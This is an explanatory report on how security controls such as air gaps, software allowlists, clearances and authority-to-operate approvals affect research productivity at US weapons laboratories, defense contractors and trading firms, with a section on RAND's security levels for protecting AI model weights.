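# Research productivity under strict security at national laboratories, defense contractors and trading firms

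## The security controls and how their cost can be measured

Nuclear weapons laboratories, defense contractors and quantitative trading firms hire highly skilled scientists and engineers, then restrict which computers they may use, what data they may move and, often, which colleagues they may talk to. Security researchers now urge developers of the most capable AI systems to adopt many of the same restrictions. These measures protect secrets but slow work down. An analyst who waits two days for a file to move between networks loses part of those two days, and a physicist who dislikes the restrictions may take a job elsewhere. The size of the loss is hard to establish. Few people have measured it, and most of what outsiders know comes from testimony, audits and court records.

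### What the organizations protect, and from whom

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their most sensitive holdings are weapon designs and the know-how to build them, which they must protect from foreign states. In 1999, after allegations that China had obtained weapons information from the laboratories, an expert committee examined how much contact with foreigners they could safely allow. Its report, the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999), estimated that perhaps 70 to 75 percent of the laboratories' work was unclassified, so strict secrecy covered a minority of it. The laboratories received some 6,398 foreign visitors and temporary researchers in 1998.

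Defense contractors are private companies that build weapons, aircraft, satellites and software for the military. They also guard classified programs against foreign states, but they must follow rules the government writes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, the classification level depends on the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

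Quantitative trading firms use mathematical models and software to decide what to buy and sell. They want to protect their code and the research behind it, mainly from departing employees and the rivals who hire them. Those employees already have legitimate access, so keeping outsiders out does little to stop them, and limits on copying matter a great deal. No government clears the firms' staff. Each firm chooses its own controls and pays for them out of its profits, so it has a reason to drop a control that slows researchers more than it protects the code.

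### The controls

An air gap separates a computer network from the internet and from less secure networks. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines it as a separation in which no physical connection joins the two systems and data moves between them only manually, under human control. A software library that takes seconds to download on an ordinary laptop therefore needs a person to bring it across the gap, and usually another to approve it.

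An endpoint is the laptop, desktop or terminal on which a person works. Administrators lock it down by removing freedoms the user would normally have, such as installing a program or plugging in a storage device. One common method is an allowlist (CISA uses the older word "whitelist"), which names the programs that may run. Any other program needs approval first. This hinders researchers more than most office staff, because researchers often need a tool that nobody in the organization has requested before.

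Exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of code, data or other secrets from an organization. An egress control is a technical limit on what data may leave a network, and how fast. Speed limits protect large files better than small ones. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to remove a terabyte, but only ten seconds to remove ten megabytes of source code. A speed limit can therefore protect a very large file with little disruption to ordinary work, while a firm whose secret is a few thousand lines of code has to inspect or block the transfers themselves.

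The remaining controls apply to people. A clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may see classified information. At the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, a "Q" authorization gives access to Top Secret nuclear weapons data, while an "L" authorization requires a lighter investigation and gives access to less. To see a document, a cleared person must also meet two requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations: a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that someone who already holds the information has determined that the person needs it for their work.

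A compartment narrows access further by restricting a body of information to named people who need it for their work. Special access programs use compartments to protect classified material beyond the normal rules, and the sensitive compartmented information (SCI) system uses them for intelligence sources and methods. As a result, two engineers with identical clearances and adjoining offices may be unable to discuss the same part.

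### AI developers and RAND's five security levels

AI developers belong in this comparison because both states and rivals might now want to steal their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American policy research organization RAND (2024), argues that the theft of future models could become a matter of national security, and it draws on defense practice for ways to prevent it. Its middle level of protection includes the Pentagon's cybersecurity standards for contractors, and its highest calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret and SCI material. In other respects, AI companies are more like trading firms. They compete for staff, ship products on short deadlines and choose most of their own controls. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market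 forces alone will not make AI companies secure enough. RAND has since extended its scale to methods and know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to build the 2024 scale. The team listed 38 ways to steal weights and worked with the experts to estimate how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then set out the measures a developer would probably need against each class. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has all the measures in SL1 to SL3.

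| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, regular software updates, commercial endpoint security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, logs of all sensitive actions, strict rules for remote work |
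| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a narrow software interface, approval by several people, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output rate, strict allowlists, a ban on unauthorized devices |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone |

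RAND worded SL5 especially cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations, and judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach it. Higher levels burden research more. RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below, but gave no figure. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on output rate, which some considered a strong defense with little effect on legitimate use and others considered useless and severely disruptive. These are the opinions of well-placed people, and their wide disagreement is a sign of how little anyone had measured.

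### What research productivity can mean

The simplest measure is the number of hours staff spend waiting for approvals, moving files by hand or traveling to a secure room. Hours are easy to count, but they leave out other effects. A team can lose few hours and still miss a milestone if the delay falls on the one step that everything else depends on. It can meet every milestone with worse results because the person who would have spotted an error was not in the compartment. It can also meet its milestones with good results for years while its best people leave. Berger (2018), a study of US rules on dangerous pathogens, separates the direct cost of compliance, in time and money, from the indirect costs that follow, such as abandoned research, lost training and the loss of an institution's ability to do the work at all. Indirect costs leave few records, and timesheets don't show experiments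 that were never proposed.

Those pathogen rules also led to a rare attempt to measure research output under security controls, and the results depended on the measure. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted who could possess certain germs and required security assessments of the people who handled them. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change, with research on another bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as the control. The restricted fields appeared to be thriving when measured by papers published, active authors and new authors. But authors in those fields also turned over faster after the change, which did not happen in the control.

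The worst result was for output per dollar. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports that papers per million dollars of research funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax, from 14 to 6 for Ebola, and from 26 to 17 for the control. If the control's decline reflects the trend in biology generally, anthrax research still lost nearly three quarters of its output per dollar and Ebola research about a third. Morse cautions against blaming the rules alone for this loss. Biodefense funding rose steeply in the same years, and a sudden increase in funding pays for buildings and new staff well before it leads to papers.

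### Steady-state cost, transition cost and a simple formula

A before-and-after comparison of this sort also mixes two costs. The steady-state cost of a control is the productivity lost in ordinary work once people are used to it. The transition cost is what an organization loses while it introduces or tightens the control, or enforces it after an incident. The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos, an ordered halt to work, is an extreme case. Forecasts need to separate the two because a single four-week halt takes about 8 percent of one year's work but less than 1 percent of a decade's, whereas a permanent drag of 5 percent takes 5 percent of both. A study of the crisis alone will overstate the steady-state cost, while a study begun ten years later may understate it, because the people who found the control intolerable have left and those who stayed no longer notice the workarounds.

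For the steady state, a little arithmetic helps to show which controls are likely to hurt. What follows is an illustration, with invented inputs. Suppose that a share *f* of working time passes through a control, and that the control makes this part of the work *k* times as long. A job that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *f* hours for the unaffected part and *fk* hours for the rest. Output per hour therefore falls to this fraction of its former level:

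**1 / (1 − *f* + *fk*)**

If a fifth of the work passes through the control and takes three times as long, then *f* = 0.2 and *k* = 3, and output falls to 1/1.4, or about 71 percent. If a control affects only 2 percent of the work but makes it take twenty times as long, output falls to about 72 percent. A rare but very slow approval can therefore reduce output about as much as a shorter delay that occurs often. An organization can lower *f* by keeping a stock of approved software inside the isolated network, so that fewer requests need to cross, or lower *k* by hiring more reviewers, so that each request clears sooner.

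The formula assumes that people do no work while they wait, so it overstates the loss for a researcher with a second project. A researcher whose next experiment depends on the last result may well lose all of the waiting time, and possibly lose track of the idea. The formula also leaves out worse results and staff departures.

### Why a productive secretive organization proves little

Under strict security, the weapons laboratories have done first-rate science, contractors have built advanced aircraft and some trading firms have made fortunes. These successes don't show that security did little to slow the work, because the organizations differ from ordinary research groups in many other ways, and several of those differences raise output on their own. A government can pay for more staff and better machines to make up for slow procedures. People who believe that their work protects the country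 may accept conditions they would refuse elsewhere. A weapons program may run for a decade, long enough to absorb delays that would ruin a product launch, and a laboratory that falls a year behind doesn't usually lose its only customer to a faster rival.

Selection is harder to see, because the staff of a secretive organization are the people who agreed to work in one. The National Academies committee thought that a life "behind the fence" was unattractive, and less productive, for most of the front-rank researchers the laboratories needed, and that the chance to do open science helped the laboratories recruit them. This was the judgment of experienced people, not a measurement. If it is right, a survey of current employees will miss many of the people the controls affect most, and some of the laboratories' success is due to their open work, which was most of what they did.

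Trading firms face stiffer competition than national laboratories or defense contractors, so their survival is somewhat better evidence that their controls are bearable. But a trading strategy loses value once rivals copy it, so controls that slow the researchers also protect the income from their research. Profit combines both effects and therefore does not measure the slowdown separately.

Measurements can also overstate the cost of security. Classified results seldom appear in journals, so a count of publications will make a secret program look less productive than it is. Managers also tend to tighten security after something has gone wrong, when output may already have been falling. A critic who compares the year before the change with the year after can easily blame the new rules for losses that the original trouble caused.

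A good test would start with similar teams doing similar work and apply the control to some of them first, ideally chosen at random, so that the others show what would have happened without it. It would change one control at a time, because the effect of an air gap can't be measured separately if new clearance rules and a new director arrive with it. The evaluators would need a record of output from before the change and a measure that secrecy itself does not distort, such as the time from a proposed experiment to a usable result, with reviewers who have access to the work grading its quality. They would have to keep measuring for a year or more after the disruption settled, and track the people who left and the projects that nobody started. AI companies could do much of this more easily than a weapons laboratory can, because they have many comparable software teams and already log most of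 what those teams do. However, half the teams would keep their open access during the trial, and a security officer who believes the threat is real has good reason to refuse.

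## Isolated networks at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories publish enough about their computing to show how an air gap works day to day, but far less about how much it slows research. Their scientists work on at least two networks. An open network connects to the internet and carries unclassified work, while an air-gapped classified network carries weapon designs and the simulations built on them.

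Most of the detail below comes from Livermore, whose computing center puts its user manuals online and also serves staff from Los Alamos and Sandia. The manuals give typical waiting times for only some steps. The closest evidence on how network isolation affects research output comes from studies of researchers in China who lost access to Google.

### The networks and who can use them

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps its unclassified supercomputers in an Open Computing Facility and its classified ones in a Secure Computing Facility. A separate network, iSNSI, handles secret national security information. The laboratory's account instructions list the machines Tuolumne and Dane in the open facility, El Capitan and Bengal in the secure one, and Pinot on iSNSI.

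The unclassified side is also divided. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced the division, it set up a "collaboration zone" that outside partners, including citizens of countries the US government considers sensitive, could reach over the internet, and a "restricted zone" for unclassified work that needed extra controls. A physicist can therefore share a machine with a foreign university without giving it access to the rest of the laboratory's unclassified computing.

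Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Quick Start Guide* requires a user to have a signed form, approved plans for classified access and a working login token for each network before moving any files across the air gap. The form, *File Interchange Service (FIS)*, also requires the name of a contact in the program that the work belongs to.

Once they have this access, scientists can write and test unclassified code on the open network, where they can look things up and download libraries. They then transfer the code to the classified network and run it with classified data. Scientists can easily bring in code and public data this way, but getting results out is much harder.

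### Moving files in

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sends most inbound files over a one-way link, which carries data from the open side to the classified side and never back. The laboratory's transfer manual describes the procedure. A computer coordinator approves the user's account, which then doesn't expire. The user logs in to a transfer server on the open side and copies the file into a directory named "TO". The server scans this directory periodically and sends the files in batches to a directory named "FROM" on the classified side, where the user logs in again to collect them.

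The procedure is inconvenient in several small ways. Users aren't notified when a file has arrived over the link. The server rejects connections from outside the laboratory, even through a virtual private network, so a scientist working from home has to connect to an on-site computer first. It doesn't accept folders, so users have to pack the contents into one archive file. It also changes spaces and hyphens in file names to underscores, which can break scripts that use the original names. For very large one-time transfers, operators copy the data to tape and carry the tape across.

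The manual describes no review of the contents of inbound files. Users are responsible for checking for viruses and confirming that a file is what it appears to be. This helps explain why the inbound route is fast. Malicious code could cross with a file and do damage on the classified side, but there would be no electronic route for sending secrets back.

### Getting results out

No electronic link runs from the classified network to the open one. Operators write files to tape and carry them to the open side, a method called "sneakernet" in a bulletin from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Most users of the classified machines have no permission to send anything out. Those who need it must specify what kinds of files they want to move, get approval from a division leader or department head, and renew the permission every year.

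Each file then goes through human review. The reviewers are derivative classifiers, employees with the authority to decide whether a document contains classified information. According to the reviewers' guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the process runs as follows:

1. The user places the file in a directory on the classified transfer server and contacts a classifier from the pool assigned to their part of the laboratory.
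2. The classifier moves the file to an area where the user can no longer change it, then copies it to another classified computer and reads it.
3. A second classifier checks the decision.
4. If both judge the file unclassified, operators transfer it by tape. If not, the system deletes the file and overwrites the space it occupied.

Only text files can take this route. Reviewers must reject any binary file, such as a compiled program, because they cannot read its contents directly. Images and films go through a separate process. A scientist may therefore be able to bring out an error message or a short table of results, but not the program that produced them.

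The review also depends on a small number of classifiers. They have to understand the work well enough to recognize a secret in it, so users may go only to the pool of classifiers that covers their field. A shortage of classifiers can stop outbound transfers, however fast the tape drives are. According to an older edition of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*, each directorate regained outbound transfers only as it refilled its pool and revised its transfer policy.

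### Bringing in outside software

Modern scientific programs depend on many smaller packages written by other people, and someone has to bring each missing package onto a classified network.

Spack, an open-source installation tool that began at Livermore, can install software on isolated machines from a "mirror", a local store of the source code for each package. According to Spack's *Tutorial setup*, the user assembles the mirror on a computer with internet access, moves it to the isolated machine and points Spack to it. Spack then checks the mirror before it tries to download anything.

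Keeping the mirror up to date is the harder problem. Wilke (2019), in *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, asked other Spack users for help with a system where code needed approval before it could enter. He guessed that approval of the first full mirror "could take a week or a month". A small weekly update might take only a few hours, but a freshly built mirror would have to go through the whole approval again. Todd Gamblin of the Spack team suggested keeping the mirror under version control to record which files had already been transferred. Another user reported that this had worked well in a previous job.

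The same user pointed out that some packages download further components during installation or when first run, so they fail on an isolated machine even if the mirror looks complete. Somebody then has to find the hidden download and rewrite that part of the package.

Laboratories can reduce the burden by having a few specialists prepare software for everyone. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Spack Deployments* describes a tool that bundles a fixed version of Spack, the settings for a particular machine, the source mirror and the finished software, so that teams can build and share the same programs offline. This lowers *f* in the earlier formula.

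Programmers also need shared services such as bug trackers and internal wikis, and each isolated network needs its own copy. Gamblin (2015) told colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that Livermore could not merge these tools across security levels, so the most it could do was consolidate them to one copy per network. He added that computing centers couldn't maintain all the copies and that small teams lacked the resources to deploy their own. Bug discussions on the classified copy also stay there unless classifiers release them.

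### How long the crossings take

The table lists the times given in these documents. They are typical figures or personal estimates, and none comes from a study that timed a sample of transfers.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound file over the one-way link | Typically 10–15 minutes | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| Inbound file by tape | Generally within 4 hours | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
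| Review of an outbound file | No time given | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| Outbound file by tape, after review | 1–2 hours | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| First approval of a full package mirror | A week or a month | Wilke, one user's guess |
| Approval of a small software update | A few hours | Wilke, one user's guess |

The long waits come from people deciding what may be transferred. Livermore's link moves a file in minutes because nobody has to approve each one, while Wilke's system held code back for review. Two air-gapped networks can therefore cause very different delays, and a developer planning one should consider the approval rules before the hardware.

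The missing figure for outbound review matters most for debugging. Suppose a fault appears only on the classified machine and takes ten attempts to fix. A cleared programmer working on that machine loses little time to the air gap. If the programmer writes each fix on the open side, ten inbound crossings at 15 minutes each add two and a half hours. If each attempt also requires an error log from the classified side, the tapes alone add another 10 to 20 hours, and two classifiers have to read ten logs. The numbers of attempts and logs are invented, but the comparison shows why it is so hard to use an uncleared specialist, such as an engineer at the computer's manufacturer, once a machine is behind the gap.

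### El Capitan's move to the classified side

Livermore avoided much of this difficulty with El Capitan, its newest large supercomputer, by getting it to work on the open side first. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) described the machine as the world's fastest, with a peak speed of 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion calculations a second.

*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes how Livermore prepared the El Capitan supercomputer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivered the hardware in the spring of 2024. Administrators gained access in June, and the first users followed on the collaboration zone, the most open of Livermore's networks. The laboratory formally accepted the machine in October. Engineers adapted the operating system to the new processors and hardened the job scheduler at full scale. They also tuned a tool that keeps thousands of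 processors from overwhelming the shared disks when they all load the same files. Problems of this kind have nothing to do with weapons, and on the open network the engineers could share evidence of them with the manufacturer without asking a classifier.

The laboratory also had to demonstrate at least three unclassified scientific programs on El Capitan. One of them, a physics code named Ares, ran a fluid-mixing problem on 2,048 of the machine's nodes, the separate computers that make it up. Its throughput was four times what it had been on 4,096 nodes of the previous machine, Sierra. In the same period, before classified operations began, researchers also used El Capitan for public science, running a tsunami warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

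*Wrap up* (Salem, 2024) reported that senior officials expected El Capitan to join the classified network in mid-March 2025. On March 13, *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) announced that the move would begin four days later, as scheduled. The main file system would start empty on the classified network, so users had to copy any data they wanted to keep elsewhere first. After the move, a group of "friendly early users" would check that the system still worked, and staff from the three laboratories would adapt and validate their codes. Other users could explore the machine but were not promised time for real work. Full production would begin in September 2025, and by October *LC User Meeting* (Gonsiorowski, 2025) listed El Capitan in the computing campaign planned for that stage.

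About six months therefore separated the move from planned production, but not all of that time should be attributed to the air gap. Tuolumne, El Capitan's smaller unclassified sibling, stayed on the open side permanently, and in March 2025 it was also still in early access. New supercomputers take a long time to become stable wherever they are. The slides give a schedule but don't separate ordinary commissioning from the extra work caused by the move, so they don't show how much delay the move added.

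Livermore has also tried to reduce the separation between classified sites. In its annual report for 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) described a new central computing environment for classified work across the nuclear weapons complex, with Livermore as the main data center. The environment is meant to speed up design cycles between sites. The laboratory gave no figure for the time saved, but the approach makes sense because people who share one classified network can work together without sending files out of it.

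### Why so much of the work stays open

The laboratories limit the effect of isolation mainly by keeping most of their science off the isolated networks. The National Academies committee estimated that 70 to 75 percent of the work was unclassified in 1999. As a rough illustration, if the remaining 25 to 30 percent took twice as long because of the controls, total output would be 77 to 80 percent of its unrestricted level, using the formula in the previous section. If all the work were behind the air gap and took twice as long, output would fall to 50 percent. The doubling is hypothetical, and the laboratory-wide average does not apply to a weapon designer who spends nearly all day on classified work.

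The classified work also draws on the open work. The committee noted that the Energy Department's laboratories carried out only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development, so they had to be able to find and apply research done elsewhere. Because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons, its scientists relied on computer models to understand how the weapons aged. Those models used public research in materials, nuclear physics, lasers and computer science. The committee therefore recommended strict secrecy for detailed designs and manufacturing know-how, and openness in the related science. It pointed out that microelectronics companies similarly publish research on the properties of materials but keep chip designs secret.

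This advice depends on a clear boundary around the secret part. The committee called for a precise definition of the protected information and for training so that staff knew what it covered. The committee as a group had no access to the classified assessments of espionage, and it worked quickly, drawing on its members' experience and a two-day symposium. It did not measure how long the administrative work created by security rules took, or compare the quality of open and classified research.

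*Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) presented the views of the laboratory's Fellows, its most distinguished researchers, on how open research helped recruitment. They said many recruits came for the open research and only later discovered interesting problems in weapons work. American candidates were scarce in some fields the laboratory needed. One advertisement for a postdoctoral post in nuclear materials drew 24 applicants, none of them a US citizen.

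The Fellows also reported that, as officials tightened the rules on foreigners that year, three of the top five candidates for a prestigious fellowship turned it down. All five were foreign nationals. The two highest-ranked candidates were among those who declined, and they told their sponsors that the situation at the laboratory was the reason. Five offers are too few to establish a rate, and the Fellows were arguing against the restrictions, but the candidates' stated reasons are direct evidence of a loss. They also show that controls meant to protect secrets can damage the unclassified research that helps a laboratory cope with secrecy.

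### What researchers lose without web search

A scientist at a classified terminal can't search the web, a small loss that recurs many times a day. Google's withdrawal from mainland China is close to an experiment on the effect of losing a search engine, because researchers there did not cause it and had no time to prepare. In 2010, after a dispute with the government, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and left the mainland market. From the middle of that year, its search engine was very hard to reach from the mainland.

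Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, measured how losing Google affected economists in mainland China. They chose economics because it needs little equipment, so access to information matters more to a researcher's work. They followed 1,141 authors in mainland China and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, who kept Google, from 2007 to 2017. They compared the change in one group with the change in the other to remove trends that affected both.

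After the withdrawal, the mainland economists published about 28 percent less than expected from the comparison, with credit for each paper divided among its authors. Citations to their work fell by about 30 percent. The drop in publications amounted to only about 0.08 of a paper per author each year, because the typical economist in the sample published little. The most cited quarter of researchers lost 39.5 percent of their publications, while the least cited lost 20 percent. Economists with foreign co-authors also lost 20 percent, which suggests that colleagues abroad could pass on some of what a search would have found. Charts of the raw data show the gap fading over time.

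The true effect may have been smaller. The fall appeared in 2011, the first full year after Google left, but an economics paper can take well over a year to get through review. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors were slower to finish late revisions of papers already under review. They found no effect in a small group who had published in the leading journals, which they attribute to those journals' longer review times. Their method excluded more than 39,000 authors who had not published both before and after 2010, and it cannot rule out that other changes in Chinese universities at the time contributed to the fall.

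Studies of inventors and companies had similar results. Zheng and Wang examined China's complete block of Google's services in June 2014 by comparing US patents by inventors in China with similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew on ideas closer to their own fields, and their inventions became less valuable. An organization that only counts finished projects could easily miss this damage. Kong, Lin and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, found that Google's 2010 withdrawal from China caused a large and lasting fall in innovation among firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The loss was greater where firms had fewer other sources. The lasting fall contrasts with the recovery among economists, and may mean that companies found it harder to replace what they had lost.

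The 28 percent figure can't be applied directly to a weapons laboratory. The economists lost one search engine but kept its Chinese rival, Baidu, and could still visit many websites directly. A weapons scientist loses the entire web at the classified terminal but can move to an open one to use it. The loss is therefore smaller for general questions about mathematics or programming. It may be larger for questions that would themselves reveal something classified, because the scientist can't type them into any public search engine or ask a colleague abroad. The studies still give laboratories a good reason to keep an open computer within easy reach of every classified desk.

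### AI models on the classified network

Since 2025 the laboratories have had another partial substitute for the web. In January of that year OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). Microsoft was to help deploy it. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado would move to a classified network and serve researchers from all three weapons laboratories.

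Like El Capitan, Venado began with unclassified work. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes projects from Venado's first year, such as a 3-billion-parameter model that predicts how materials crack. Mark Chadwick, who oversees computing and theory at the laboratory, said the move to classified work had always been planned but happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

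On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado inside the classified network, seven months after the agreement. The laboratory said Venado would support work on subjects including plutonium aging and protection against biological threats. It also planned another AI machine for 2026, to be used for basic scientific research.

With a model inside the air gap, a programmer can ask about an error without leaving the classified terminal, and can show the model classified code or data that may not be entered into a public chatbot. Some debugging that would once have required an outbound transfer could then stay inside. The announcement contains no measurements, so it does not show how much time this saves. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in the announcement that AI could turn years of scientific work into months,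 but he was speaking at the launch of his own company's product.

The model also has the problems of any other software on an isolated network. It can draw only on its training data and what users give it, and it can't look up a paper published last week. A researcher on an open network may get an improved model on the day of its release, but colleagues on the classified network must wait for someone to approve, transfer and test it. A month's delay puts them further behind when AI is improving quickly.

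## Locked-down workstations and software approval in defense work

Security can slow a defense contractor's engineers even if they never use an air-gapped network. Their employer decides which programs run on their laptops, and approval to run new software on a military network can take a year or more. Evidence on these delays comes mainly from interviews, staff surveys and estimates by people who work with the approval process. The most detailed studies of how security hinders everyday work took place at a civilian agency and a commercial company, so their numbers apply only roughly to contractors.

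### What an engineer may do on a work computer

Contractors' unclassified computers often hold technical data that the government restricts but does not classify, such as drawings of an aircraft part. Defense contracts require companies that hold this data to follow Special Publication 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since November 2025 the Defense Department has been phasing in a certification program to check that companies meet the standard.

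The version that applies to defense contracts has 110 requirements. Several of them affect an engineer's ordinary day:

- Administrator rights go only to people whose jobs require them, so most engineers can't change system settings.
- The company must control what users install, and either block unauthorized programs or allow only approved ones.
- The company must control USB drives and other removable media. Nobody may use a portable drive that has no identifiable owner.
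- Phones and tablets may connect to the company's systems only under its control.
- The screen must lock after a period of inactivity.
- The network must block connections by default and allow exceptions, so the web usually works but some online services don't.

The standard lets each company decide many details, including how many minutes pass before the screen locks and how quickly the IT department must answer a request for a new program. A contractor can comply whether it takes an afternoon or a month to approve a tool.

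32 CFR Part 117 sets tighter rules for classified computers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has to authorize a contractor's system before that system can hold classified data for the Defense Department. Engineers on such a system have no internet access and generally can't install anything themselves. They need specific permission to copy files to removable media, and they usually leave their phones outside the room.

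### Approval for one new program

Software needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it runs on a military network, which means a senior official must decide to let the system run and accept the risk. Porchia and Finkenstadt (2025) mapped the procedure in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*, using published rules and 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force personnel. Graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School conducted the interviews in fall 2024.

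Suppose an engineer at an Air Force base wants an analysis program that nobody there has used before. At the 42nd Communications Squadron, one of the units in the study, the request would go through these steps:

1. The system's owner submits a document that sets out its security requirements.
2. The squadron looks for the program on the base's list of approved products, then on the Air Force's list.
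3. If the program is on neither list, a local board considers how it would affect the mission and approves or denies the request.
4. The board's approval sends the request to an Air Force cyber center in Illinois, and a second Air Force center reviews the code for vulnerabilities.
5. A security manager passes the center's recommendation to the squadron's commander.
6. An authorizing official makes the final decision. An approval lasts three years.

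A program that is already on a list avoids most of this work, which helps office staff more than researchers with unusual needs.

A complete system, such as an online service that will handle military data, needs far more documentation. At the time of the interviews, the Air Force followed the Risk Management Framework. Officials rate the harm a breach would cause as low, moderate or high, then choose matching security measures from a NIST catalog. The system's owner puts the measures in place, assessors test them, and the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring continues after approval, and a major change can restart the process.

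Much of the work is entering evidence into a government database. Porchia and Finkenstadt's map includes 17 such tasks that must be done in order, which takes from a few weeks to more than six months, depending largely on the quality of the documents. Interviewees said that few people are formally trained in the process and that offices apply it differently, so most applicants discover their mistakes only at final approval.

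In a sequence this long, even small error rates cause many returns. Suppose each of the 17 tasks has a 10 percent chance of containing a mistake that sends the package back. About 17 percent of packages would get through without a return. If better training cut the chance of a mistake to 2 percent, about 71 percent would get through, which could save applicants months without lowering the security standard.

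Approvals can also stall when too few people have the authority to grant them. Until recently, high-ranking officials each had to sign off on major and minor decisions for many Air Force systems. The Air Force has since let them delegate some decisions to cybersecurity staff and operational leaders who know the systems better.

### How long approval takes, and what the wait costs

Porchia and Finkenstadt put the expected time for an authorization at 6 to 18 months, with some cases reaching 24. According to FedTech (2025), a working group of government and industry specialists wrote in a playbook that authorization takes six months to three years, and that the delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million to a system's operating costs. In a survey of federal IT decision-makers, described in a sponsored article in Defense One (2026), typical waits were 12 to 18 months or longer, and no respondent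 reported a wait of less than six months.

These estimates agree well enough to show that long waits are common, but none is an average from a complete record of applications. Companies that sell faster approval have a reason to publicize slow cases, and the Defense One article is paid content. The estimates may also cover different periods, since one organization might count the months it spent preparing documents and another only the months after it submitted them.

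During an 18-month wait for software approval, engineers keep using their old tools, so the loss depends on how much better the new one is. In a made-up example, if a program would save a ten-person team 5 percent of its time, the team loses about nine months of one person's work over the wait. The loss is modest when a tool only makes existing work a little faster, but a team that can't do an experiment without the software loses the whole experiment. Staff may also stop asking for tools if they expect the answer to come after the project ends.

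### Slow computers and the "Fix Our Computers" letter

In January 2022 Michael Kanaan, director of operations for the Air Force's AI program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an open letter to the Defense Department. He asked it to "fix our computers" before buying another plane, tank or ship, and wrote that he had spent an hour the previous day waiting to log on. The post drew more than 1,700 reactions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

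In a joint reply, the chief information officers of the department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force acknowledged "a lot of work to do" on the user experience and said they had not been idle (Breaking Defense, 2022). Kanaan's experience was not unique. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *DOD wants JADC2; service members still want working computers*, an article on the military's plans for data-driven warfare, reported that logging on and opening email took anywhere from 10 minutes to almost an hour.

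The survey results are milder than the letter. In 2023 the Defense Business Board, a panel that advises the department on management, reported that 80 percent of customers of the Joint Service Provider, which runs IT for the Pentagon, rated their experience as average or worse. That figure combines people who thought the service was ordinary with people who thought it was terrible. In a broader General Services Administration survey of defense employees that year, just over 26 percent were dissatisfied with their IT support and just over 27 percent with their equipment, though more were satisfied than dissatisfied (Government Executive, 2023). Neither survey measured lost hours or separated security from other causes.

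Much of what the letter describes has causes besides security, though it is often cited as evidence that security slows defense work. Government Executive reported complaints about overloaded processors and applications that their makers no longer supported. The table gives a rough breakdown of the causes of four common delays.

| Delay | Part due to security | Part due to equipment or administration |
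|---|---|---|
| A very slow login | Identity checks, encryption, scanning software | Old processors, congested networks |
| A screen that locks during a long experiment | The lock itself | Little or none |
| Months to open an account | The decision on who should have access | Queues and missed handovers |
| A rejected approval package | The review of security measures | Poor training, inconsistent instructions |

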